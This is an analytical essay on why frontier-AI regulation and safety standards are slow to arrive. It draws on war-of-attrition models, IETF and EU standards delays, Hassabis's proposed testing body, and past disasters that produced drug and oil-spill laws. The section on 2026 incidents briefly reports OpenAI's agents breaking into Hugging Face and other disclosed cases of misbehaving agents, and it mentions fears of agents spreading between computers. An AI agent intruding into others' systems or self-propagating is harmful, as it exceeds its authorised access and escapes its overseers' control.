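Gan counts these dates from the start of the pause, so they are not deadlines for reaching an agreement. Negotiating slowly can still do harm if the follower narrows the gap in the meantime. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Unlike the players in an ordinary war of attrition, the two countries may wait so long that no agreement would hold.

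The numbers come from an invented scenario with assumed national values, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also leaves out the risk that transparency can expose military secrets, which may matter more to governments than inspectors' salaries. Even if a pause would work, racing remains an equilibrium because neither country gains by stopping while the other continues.

Verifying a joint pause would also require first knowing where the chips are. This week members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips they believe the company Megaspeed diverted to China. Huang says he was unaware of it. If Washington has trouble tracing American chips, inspectors in a joint pause would have an even harder job.

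### Waiting in order to learn

Officials may delay a rule to avoid a burden, but they may also have a good reason to wait if the rule would be hard to undo and they expect to learn soon whether it is the right one.

Suppose a rule costs 10 to introduce, and that cost can't be recovered. The rule has an even chance of addressing the real danger, which would make it worth 30, and is otherwise worth nothing. Introducing it now is worth 15 − 10 = 5 on average. If the government can learn within a year whether the rule works, it can wait and introduce it only if it does. On average, waiting is worth (30 − 10)/2 = 10, minus any harm from the delay. If a year without a useful rule causes harm of L, the average loss is L/2, so waiting is better if L is below 10.

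The case for waiting is much weaker if the government can undo the rule. If repeal would recover 8 of the 10, acting now is worth 9 on average, and waiting is better only if L is below 2. If nobody would learn anything during the year, there is no case for waiting. If the harm could be an irreversible disaster, L may be far larger than the cost of any rule.

This argument favours rules, such as a duty to report incidents, that are easy to repeal and give officials information that would help them write the next law. It also supports ARI's demand for emergency powers, since a government gains little from learning about a danger it cannot act on.

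California is the closest example of this. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He accepted that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, but he wanted a law based on better evidence. He asked experts for a report, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The industry had fought SB 1047, and SB 53 requires much less of it, so the delay may have served the industry's interests as well as the need for evidence.

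The idea that governments wait in order to learn fits the federal record less well. The White House has commissioned a report and ordered agencies to design tests, which is consistent with wanting to learn. But the June order ruled out its use for compulsory licensing before any of those tests existed. An official who did not yet know whether licences were necessary would have had reason to keep that option open.

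### Simple opposition

Some of the people who delay regulation don't want it. The June order begins with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance, speaking about the Accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

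Political donations may strengthen that preference. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Such donations do not prove that the donors shaped the policy, because a president who already favoured light regulation would attract them anyway.

Better evidence comes from how opponents of regulation respond when another government tries to act. A legislator who was only waiting for others to go first would welcome a law in Illinois. But Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that opponents had spent a year trying to block state laws while "running down the clock" on a federal framework. People who want to prevent every government from acting are not waiting for another one to go first.

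A company that supports federal pre-emption of state laws may sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, since it pays part of the cost of each state law it must obey. The test is whether it also supports a serious federal rule to replace the state laws.

### Telling the three accounts apart

The accounts predict different reactions to the same events.

| Event | A party that hopes others will pay | A party that is waiting to learn | A party that opposes the rule |
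|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else offers to bear the cost | Accepts quickly | Waits if the evidence is still missing | Still refuses |
| Strong new evidence of danger to the public | Moves only if its own cost of delay rises | Moves | Looks for reasons to do nothing |
| Another government acts first | Welcomes it | Welcomes it and studies the results | Tries to block or repeal the law |

These reactions are hard to tell apart in practice. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face provides new evidence and also makes it politically harder to do nothing, so a government that responds could be learning from the evidence or conceding to pressure. People also have mixed motives, and motives can differ among the many people in the White House. Its vetting of new models looks like a response to evidence, while its campaign against state laws looks like opposition.

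More evidence should arrive around mid-February 2027, when the task force's 120 days end. If the science advisers report serious dangers and the White House then supports a binding law, the months of study will look like an honest effort to learn. If it still refuses, its response to a bill like SAFE, under which the government pays for the testing, will be informative. If the sponsors also reduced the burden on companies and the administration accepted the bill without any new evidence of danger, that would suggest the dispute had been mainly about who pays.

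## Why do technical safety standards come late?

A government that has decided to regulate frontier AI might still have to wait for standards bodies, whose committees can take years to agree. Part of that time goes into difficult technical work, but members who all want a standard may also hold out for the version that suits them best.

### How a committee reaches consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that the Internet runs on. It publishes its records, so outsiders can follow its procedure.

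1. People who see a technical problem form a working group, with the approval of a steering group.
2. Anyone may submit a draft solution. Members debate it by email and at three meetings a year, and the authors revise it. A draft lapses if nobody revises it for six months.
3. The chair of the working group decides whether the draft has "rough consensus", which means the support of well over half of the active participants.
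4. The steering group reviews the draft, invites comments from the whole organisation, and publishes it or sends it back.

ISO defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group with an interest in the outcome. Under rules like this, a determined minority can delay a standard for a long time.

A member of a standards committee may benefit from holding out for a standard that matches its own product. A firm whose product already works the way the standard requires has nothing to redesign, and it may collect patent royalties from the others. An AI company would gain in the same way if a standard adopted its own testing method, because its rivals would have to rebuild theirs.

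The firm whose proposal becomes the standard could in principle pay the others to accept it. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) explains that this seldom happens because payments between competitors might break antitrust law, and firms might submit weak proposals just to be paid to withdraw them. If the members also fail to compromise, they are left in a war of attrition, in which each can only wait for the others to concede.

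### Committees and markets

The alternative to a committee is to let firms launch competing designs and see which one the others follow. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) found that a committee is slower but more likely to get everyone to use the same design, and does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed.

Suppose, for example, that each of two firms gains 10 if both use its own design, 6 if both use its rival's, and nothing if their designs are incompatible. Each round of delay reduces these gains by a tenth. In the market, each firm decides every round whether to launch or wait, and if both launch at once, they are stuck with incompatible designs. In the committee, each firm decides every round whether to insist or give way, and if both give way at once, they toss a coin. The results below assume that both firms follow the same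 strategy and that neither could do better by changing it.

| | Market | Committee | Coin toss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 1.4 | 3.7 | None |
| Chance of incompatible designs | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected gain for each firm | 5.4 | 6.3 | 8 |

The coin toss does best because it saves the time the committee spends arguing. Farrell and Saloner also found that a committee works better if its members remain free to launch their own designs while they negotiate. For AI, this suggests that companies should keep publishing and using their own tests while a standards body deliberates.

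Firms largely follow compatibility standards without being forced to, because a firm that ignores one may have a product that works with nobody else's. But an AI company can ignore a safety standard and still sell its model, so it may prefer having no standard to having a strict one. In that case, choosing between two versions by coin toss would not satisfy the company, because it is not waiting for a better version.

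### How waiting can select the better proposal

A coin toss may pick the worse design, but the committee in Farrell and Simcoe's model can do better. Each of two firms knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. When the committee adopts a proposal of quality q, the winning firm gets W × q and the losing firm L × q, where W is larger than L. A firm's payoff from conceding depends on its rival's proposal and not its own, but it gains more from holding out if its own proposal is good. Firms with better proposals therefore wait longer, so the worse proposal drops out first.

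The cost of this selection depends on vested interest, v = (W − L)/L, which measures how much more the winner gets than the loser. A firm with a proposal of quality q concedes when delay has reduced the value of a standard to a fraction

[K(q)/μ]^v

of what it was at the start. Here μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals at least as good as q. If v is zero, the fraction is 1 and nobody waits.

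Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a standard loses value at 10% a year while the committee waits. An immediate coin toss then produces a standard worth 0.50 on average. The table compares this with leaving the firms to settle the dispute themselves, and with letting a neutral member break the deadlock at the best moment.

| Winner's payoff compared with the loser's | Average wait if the firms fight it out | Value if they fight it out | Value with a neutral member |
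|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 times | 1.1 years | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 3 times | 4.5 years | 0.46 | 0.55 |

When vested interest is small, the committee does better than a coin toss because it finds the better proposal quickly. When the winner gets three times as much as the loser, the firms wait so long that a coin toss would have been better. The neutral member steps in after about 17 months in the second row and 10 months in the third. This member knows nothing about the proposals and picks one at random, but a firm with a poor proposal would have conceded by then.

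Greater impatience does not reduce the loss from delay, because if the standard loses value twice as fast, the firms wait half as long and lose the same share of its value. Lowering the firms' vested interest, for example through rules on patent licensing, does reduce the loss.

Farrell and Simcoe warn that their model may overstate how well committees choose, because it assumes that only quality makes a firm willing to wait. A large firm may also hold out longer because it needs the standard less than a small firm does. A committee on AI testing might then choose the method of whichever company can send the most staff to meetings.

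### Commercial stakes on the Internet

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured the effect of private interests on 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups considered. The drafts were submitted between 1993 and 2003, as the Internet changed from a largely academic network into a business. For drafts that became standards, the average delay between first submission and last revision was 774 days, or more than two years.

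Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of organisations on a working group's mailing list with .com or .net addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% in 2001.

Commercial groups might also have been slower because they had harder technical problems. To help rule this out, Simcoe compared how much commercial participation slowed standards with how much it slowed documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse, such as experimental proposals and guidance. These documents go through the same procedure, often in the same working group, but firms have little reason to fight over them.

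Simcoe found that each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, so a rise of 30 points added nearly eight months. Other methods of comparison gave estimates of 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. The effect was strongest in the areas closest to new applications, where technology was changing fastest. Simcoe also found signs that standards with academic or non-profit authors took longer, perhaps because those authors had less to offer in a compromise, but this result was less robust.

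Eight months is about 30% of the average time, so most of the two years had other causes. Some of the extra time may have been useful. In Simcoe's model, which is not a war of attrition, members can make concessions and the technology improves while they talk. The delay is excessive only when members have private interests at stake and lose something by conceding.

AI standards are more like the IETF's contested standards than its uncontested ones, because the technology changes quickly and the companies involved compete directly. The older Internet protocols were easier to agree on because engineers settled them before much money depended on them. Frontier AI companies were worth hundreds of billions of dollars before anyone had agreed how to test their models.

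### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act relies on standards for its rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the Act means by, say, an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce the standards by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed that date and expected to continue into 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the work, in effect relaxing the consensus procedure. They gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed a draft that had passed its public consultation to skip the final vote.

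The duties were set to start before companies had the standards. The Act let the Commission write its own specifications if standards failed to arrive, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the duties instead. The Commission wanted to tie their start to the availability of standards and set a latest possible start date. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates.

| High-risk AI | Original start | Start as finally adopted |
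|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Nobody has made a comparison like Simcoe's for JTC 21, so it is unclear how much of its delay came from members holding out. Translating broad legal duties into measurable tests was also difficult. But the postponement weakened any pressure on the companies' experts to compromise. Their employers had faced legal uncertainty if the duties started without a standard, but once they could expect a postponement, a missing standard gave them more time. The Commission's original proposal would have made this worse, because each month of disagreement could have delayed the law by another month, up to the backstop date.

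The Act sets different dates for the general-purpose models at the frontier. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Instead of waiting for a standard, companies can rely on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting about a thousand participants. The experts published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

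The experts could finish without Meta because they did not need its consent. They also had an easier job than JTC 21 because they could leave open much of the hardest technical question, which tests to use. Companies following the code must assess serious risks with up-to-date methods, but they have much of the choice over the tests. This is part of the reason the code avoided the long delay.

### A circular wait at the frontier

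A precise law on frontier AI needs standards that define what counts as a pass. To write them, a standards body needs test methods that somebody has tried and found reliable. Developing those methods requires access to the most capable models, often before release. Companies control that access, and without a law they can refuse it or limit what testers publish.

Everyone involved can give a good reason for waiting. Legislators can say that the tests are not ready, testers can say that they have not seen the models, and companies can say that they will open their models to testers when their rivals have to do the same. The standoff may last even if nobody is holding out for a better deal, as parties do in a war of attrition, because each party needs something that another has not yet produced.

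The federal government has its own testers, but they have had little stability. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lost its director in July 2026 after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports a belief that the centre had lost influence in a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding people for that reason makes the job harder to fill, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

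Giving outside testers access is the easiest way to break the circle, since a company can do it without waiting for a law or a standard. In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a sequence in which outside parties test AI systems, the tests become standards, and the standards inform policy (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). A legislature could also start with access by requiring companies to admit testers before anyone has agreed what a model must do to pass.

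### Hassabis's testing body

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide testing body on 14 July 2026. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers at the industry's expense under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The proposal, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, takes the steps in Clark's order:

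1. Companies voluntarily share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release.
2. The body develops tests with the companies' help and updates them, perhaps every quarter. It later writes secret tests of its own, so that companies cannot train their models to pass them.
3. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a frontier model must pass them before anyone can release it in the United States.

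Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they built a frontier model, so the burden would fall on the companies most able to bear it. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger required one.

Companies gained a new reason to want a standards body in June, when the lack of a standard began to affect them directly. The government made Anthropic suspend its most powerful models, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

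The proposal won unusually wide support. Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Kahn reports that even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had reportedly helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor.

Critics doubted that an industry could police itself. Kahn cites a consultancy's finding that in the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none, although at least 13 firms seemed to deserve it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

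Bengio's point matters because Hassabis's third step begins only when the tests are good enough, and he does not say who would decide that. A company that wanted to avoid compulsory testing could keep finding faults in the tests, and some of its objections would be correct. Axios reports that Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the board. These members could act as the neutral member in Farrell and Simcoe's model if they had the power to end the argument.

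The federal part of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were unclear.

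The three companies agreed on the outline within about ten weeks, so rivalry between them was not the main obstacle at this stage. But they agreed only to create a body. They still have to decide which tests it uses and what happens to a model that fails, and those decisions would delay one company's model and let another's through.

### Is slow consensus worth the wait?

Defenders of consensus argue that a standard works better when its users have had time to improve and accept it. Simcoe found some support for this in earlier drafts of his study. Standards that took longer received more citations, while the IETF's other documents showed no such pattern. But important standards may both take longer and attract more citations, so the extra time may not have improved them. The IETF also kept up with the Internet's rapid growth, which suggests that a standards body can succeed with slow procedures.

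The defence of waiting is weaker when delay harms people outside the committee. In the second row of the earlier table, the firms lose value at 10% a year, and the standard they end up with is worth 0.59 to them. If the public loses value at 50% a year, because accidents happen in the meantime or the tests go out of date, the standard is worth only 0.43 to the public after the same wait. The public would have done better with the coin toss, even though the firms did better by waiting.

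Tests for frontier models go out of date especially quickly. If Hassabis is right that they need quarterly updates, more than eight updates would be due in the time the IETF took to produce an average standard. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) reports that the chief strategist of the technology firm Tribeca Softtech therefore preferred quick, imperfect standards to slow, perfect ones for evaluating AI agents. He also expected a body modelled on FINRA to reflect its members' interests, a problem that faster standard-setting would not solve.

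Consensus committees are better suited to the parts of a safety regime that change slowly, such as definitions, incident reports and auditors' qualifications. Many countries need to share these, and a mistake in them would be awkward to correct. A small body with a neutral majority could handle the tests, publishing a version, seeing how it fails and replacing it a few months later.

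## Do disasters end such standoffs?

Companies, governments and committees can wait for years if waiting does them little harm, but a disaster could change that within days. The crisis hypothesis is that reforms come sooner when conditions become much worse. Economists have tested it on inflation, deficits and trade rules. Americans often describe the history of their safety laws similarly, as a series of bills that passed only after people had died.

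### Why a crisis might help

Drazen and Grilli (1990), in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, adapted the model of delayed stabilization to ask whether a crisis can be good for a country. In their version, the government covers its deficit by printing money while the two groups hold out. If inflation becomes very high, waiting hurts more and one group concedes sooner. The crisis does damage, but it also shortens the standoff, so the country can be better off overall.

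When a crisis shortens the wait in the simple two-party game, the public gains but the parties don't. In the earlier example, the parties expected to wait three months and lose 3 each. If a crisis doubles what each party loses per month of delay, the expected wait falls to a month and a half, and each party still expects to lose 3. If the public loses 100 for every month without the reform, its expected loss falls from 300 to 150.

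That holds only if the crisis does not change the public's monthly loss, H. The public expects to lose H × g/(2c) in total, where c is the parties' own cost of delay. A crisis that doubles both H and c leaves this total at 300, while one that doubles H but raises c by only a tenth increases it to 545. A crisis therefore helps the public only if it raises the parties' cost of delay proportionally more than it raises the public's loss.

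The parties themselves can gain if the crisis plainly hurts one of them more. Alesina and colleagues expect concessions to come fastest in this case. In the example, the weaker party would give in on the first day and pay 8, which it could have expected to lose anyway. The other would pay 2 instead of losing an expected 8.

These benefits depend on the government being neutral between the groups. A government that favoured one group could let conditions deteriorate until the other gave in.

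### Tests on inflation and deficits

A country with extreme inflation will usually have less of it a few years later, whether or not the crisis prompted a reform. To account for this, Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, tested whether the worst performers among more than 150 countries later did better than those with moderately bad problems. A return to normal might bring a country with 1,000% inflation down to the level of a country with 40%, but it should not bring it any lower.

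Easterly and Drazen found such reversals after extremely high inflation and after extreme black-market premiums, which measure how far the street price of foreign currency exceeds the official one. They did not find them after large budget deficits, large current-account deficits (a country's excess of payments abroad over receipts) or falling income per person. They think the pattern of foreign aid may help to explain the results. Another possibility is that inflation hurts nearly everyone at once, while a deficit hurts few people until lenders become unwilling to keep lending.

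Alesina and colleagues used yearly data for rich and poor countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a year as a crisis for a country if its deficit or inflation was in the worst 25% of the sample, meaning a deficit above 4.75% of national income or inflation above 14.05%. They estimated how much more the deficit or inflation fell after a crisis year than after an ordinary one, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in the same year.

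| Estimated fall after a crisis year, in percentage points | Countries with a directly elected president | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit, after one year | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Deficit, after four years | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Inflation, after one year | 11.6 | 3.7 |
| Inflation, after four years | 24.7 | 11.0 |

Crises mattered in both groups of countries, but presidential governments responded faster. Alesina and colleagues also used a seven-point scale of how far other institutions constrain a country's leader. Their estimates imply that a deficit crisis led governments to cut the deficit by 3.6 points within a year where leaders were least constrained, and by 1.2 points where they were most constrained. They argue that a strong government can overrule the groups that hold out. The United States has a directly elected president, but Congress, the courts and the states constrain the president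 heavily. The first finding therefore suggests a faster response to a crisis there, while the second suggests a smaller one within a year.

Reforms would follow crises even if crises did nothing to settle political conflicts, because a country without a large deficit has no need to cut one. Alesina and colleagues accept that this makes the hypothesis hard to test, and they call it premature to treat it as conventional wisdom. So they ask instead which countries, among those already in crisis, respond more.

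The comparison between presidential and parliamentary countries is more convincing than the link between crises and reforms alone. In deficit crises, presidential countries had smaller deficits on average than parliamentary ones, 6.6% of national income against 7.7%, and still cut them by more. A return to normal cannot easily explain that, though it may explain part of the result for inflation, since presidential countries started with higher inflation.

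The size of the crisis matters too. When Alesina and colleagues counted only deficits above 7.95% as crises, the effects became stronger, and deficits above 10.6% shrank more than proportionally. This qualifies the result of Easterly and Drazen, who did not find an effect for deficits. Hamann and Prati, who studied very high inflation, similarly found that stabilizations succeeded more often when prior inflation had been higher.

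### Reforms that can wait

The evidence is much weaker for reforms that free up markets. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) used seven measures of how far governments had liberalized trade, banking, farming and other sectors in 70 countries between 1973 and 2006. It compared the five years from the start of a banking, inflation or debt crisis with other years. Democracies liberalized no more after a crisis than at other times, and autocracies undid some of their earlier reforms.

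Gokmen and colleagues attribute this to who can threaten the government. In a democracy, voters become more divided after a crisis, which leads to deadlock. An autocrat fears losing power and protects influential businesses to keep their support.

*Crises, What Crises?* (Campos, Hsiao and Nugent, 2010) similarly found, using data from about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000, that political crises did more than economic ones to bring about structural reform. *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* (Campos and Nugent, 2011), a summary of the same research, reports that political crises often helped trade reform but frequently set back labour market reform. By contrast, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Crisis* (2012), a study of post-communist countries, found that the worse an economic crisis was, the faster the later reforms were.

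The difference between the two kinds of reform may be how long a country can manage without them. Alesina and colleagues point out that hyperinflation or an exploding deficit cannot go on for long, whereas a country can live with trade restrictions for decades. An unregulated AI frontier is more like the trade restrictions, because nothing forces a government to act by a certain date.

AI regulation is more like inflation in another respect, because an accident with an AI system would draw attention to the rules for AI systems. Similarly, a banking crisis shows voters what is wrong with the rules for banks, though not what is wrong with farm subsidies. Research described on an LSE blog supports earlier case studies in which financial regulation was lenient in booms and stricter in recessions, with crises as possible turning points.

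### The drug bill of 1933

In 1933, American law did not require companies to check that a medicine was safe before selling it. That year Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, calls the next five years "a campaign of attrition". Throughout that time some new law was almost certain to pass, but the bill's few committed supporters fought to keep the parts they thought essential. They could probably have had a weak law early, but they held out for a stronger one.

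The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the old law, had tried to shock the public into supporting a new one. It put together an exhibit of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors", according to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that by 1937 Congress had resolved most of the arguments over the bill but still had not passed it.

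That June, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors used against streptococcal infections. The company's chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". In September and October, the elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

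The FDA could seize the medicine only because it was called an elixir. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not, so the company had mislabelled it. If the label had said "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, a little over eight months after the first reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association. The deaths also led Congress to make the law stricter. An added section required manufacturers to submit an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it (USP, *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*).

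Ballentine wrote for the FDA, which gained power from the law, and the bill might have passed within a year or two anyway because its main disputes were over. The new-drug section is stronger evidence of the disaster's effect, because it addressed exactly the failure that had killed people. The deaths seem to have given Congress a reason to finish the bill and the public a reason to demand more from it. Congress had already worked out most of the compromises, so the disaster did not have to end a standoff between evenly matched sides.

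### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The second American drug law, the Drug Amendments of 1962, followed a disaster that happened mostly abroad. In the late 1950s the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had used the 1938 law to refuse approval for it in the United States. News of the birth defects still helped to pass the 1962 bill, which was already pending.

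The amendments mainly added a requirement that manufacturers prove a drug effective as well as safe. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and existing American law had just dealt with it successfully. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill had grown out of an investigation into drug prices. Congress used the shock of thalidomide to pass this existing bill, although it was only loosely connected to the disaster.

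The FDA remarks in an older history that 1938 was neither the first nor the last time Congress passed a public health bill only after a medical disaster. Many scholars say the same of regulation in general. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a commonplace that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. It contrasts this with capture theory, in which industries obtain the regulation that suits them.

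Anyone who starts with a law and looks back for a disaster will usually find one, so a fair test also has to count the disasters after which Congress passed no law.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days, causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The House passed a bill on drilling safety and liability at the end of July, two weeks after engineers stopped the flow. The Senate never voted on it, and Congress has never passed a comprehensive drilling-safety law in response.

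The size of the disaster cannot explain the difference from 1938, since the spill dominated the news for months. Three other differences probably mattered.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, officials could act without Congress, whereas in 1937 the FDA had no comparable power over untested drugs. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for several months, broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety, and wrote new rules for wells. These measures made drilling safer, but they also reduced the pressure for a law, and a later administration relaxed some of the rules.

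BP also paid a large part of the cost. In June 2010 it agreed to set aside $20 billion to compensate victims, so fewer of them needed Congress to act.

Finally, senators disagreed about who should bear the cost of a law. Federal law limited an oil company's liability for economic damage from an offshore spill to $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules. Supporters of reform wanted to remove the limit. Opponents replied that smaller drillers could not insure themselves against unlimited claims and would have to leave the business to large companies. The disaster did not settle this argument, which resembles the one over AI licences and start-ups.

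In 2012 Congress did pass a law that sent most of the civil penalties from the BP spill to the Gulf states. Legislators found it easier to share out BP's money than to decide which companies should pay for safety. Congress had responded differently to an oil spill two decades earlier. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after debating bills on oil spill liability for more than a decade.

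In these four cases, a disaster was most likely to produce a law when a bill was nearly ready and no agency could fill the gap by itself. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but this pattern gives a more useful prediction for AI than the general claim that disasters bring reform.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the autumn OpenAI disclosed other cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from before the break-in. If these incidents ended a standoff, companies and governments should have behaved differently afterwards.

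| 2026 | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone (February) and says it favours a pause only if others join (June) | Trump asks for up to 30 days' access to new models (2 June); officials make Anthropic suspend its most powerful models (June) |
| July | The Hugging Face break-in; Hassabis proposes a testing body; 1,386 employees sign a statement in favour of pacing | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
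| September | Company heads call for more oversight; Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators and OpenAI follows | Trump hosts the signing of the Accord, a voluntary deal |
| October to early December | OpenAI discloses that it held back a model; Anthropic puts off training its next one by at least six weeks | A task force sets dates for the voluntary pledges; House and Senate members offer three bills |

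The break-in cannot have prompted Washington's toughest known action against a company, the suspension of Anthropic's models, which came earlier. It cannot have prompted the FRONTIER Act either, because the sponsors took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill and so had started before the break-in.

The break-in seems to have mattered more to the companies. Fear of a larger swarm was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, but he wrote about two months after the break-in, and Anthropic might have taken the same steps without it.

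The public also gave AI a higher priority than in the previous December, though the polls do not show why. Rising electricity bills and the company heads' own warnings are at least as plausible a cause as a break-in at a firm most people had never heard of.

### What a small incident can change

The damage from an incident is already done when people argue about a rule, and waiting longer does not add to it. The incident makes delay worse for a company only if the company now expects more harm in the coming months than it did before.

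Suppose a company thinks that each month without a rule carries a 1% chance of an incident costing it 50, and that delay costs it another 0.5 a month in other ways. Its cost of delay is then 1 a month. If an incident persuades it that the chance is 3%, its cost of delay rises to 2. With two such companies and a gap of 6, the expected wait falls from three months to one and a half. If each company then hires enough security staff to bring its own risk back to 1%, the wait returns to three months, even if the danger to everyone else has not changed.

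The break-in probably had a small effect of this kind. Part of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which could not have ended the argument by conceding. Anthropic's successful stock-market debut four months later suggests that investors did not expect such incidents to cost the industry much. OpenAI's later disclosures point to another limit, which is that an incident only the company knows about cannot put pressure on politicians. A law requiring companies to report incidents therefore also makes each incident more likely to change something.

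Public attention also fades. In the simple game, if an incident doubles both parties' cost of delay for one month, the chance that one of them concedes during that month rises from 28% to 49%. A month in the news therefore helps a good deal if the parties only need to agree, but much less if they have to pass a law, since the 1938 act took eight months even though the bill was nearly ready.

Legislators are better prepared for the next incident than they were for the last, because they now have three bills with many details worked out. But the events of 1962 suggest that Congress may pass whichever bill is closest to a vote, whatever the accident was about. For example, if an accident came from AI that was improving too quickly for its developers to control, Congress might pass FRONTIER, which does not directly aim to limit how fast AI improves.

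The Interior Department's role after Deepwater Horizon suggests that an AI accident might not lead to legislation. The White House already vets new models informally. After an accident, it could vet them more strictly and announce that it had dealt with the problem, which would reduce the pressure on Congress to act. A later president could then drop the vetting as easily as this one began it.

### Would a large one leave time?

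A larger disaster would make delay worse for everyone, including companies and politicians, so it would be more likely to end the argument. But the law would pass only after the damage was done.

The 1937 tragedy was limited in scale because the supply of the elixir was fixed. Massengill had made 240 gallons, and inspectors, doctors and druggists recovered 234 gallons and a pint. The rest killed more than 100 people. Amodei fears AI agents that spread from computer to computer, and nobody could count how many of those remained or be sure they had found them all.

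Congress acted within weeks in the 2008 financial crisis and when COVID-19 struck, but the laws it passed mainly spent money, which the government already knew how to do. An AI law needs inspectors, tests and standards that are not yet ready. Most of the SAFE bill's measures, apart from its emergency halting power, would take effect only after 18 months.

A simple calculation shows what a government risks by waiting for a disaster to change minds. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of a warning, meaning a disaster bad enough to make Congress pass a law but still recoverable, and a 1% chance of an irrecoverable disaster. Assume also that the law removes the danger once it takes effect.

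- If Congress passes the law now, and it takes effect after 18 months, it arrives in time with a probability of 84%.
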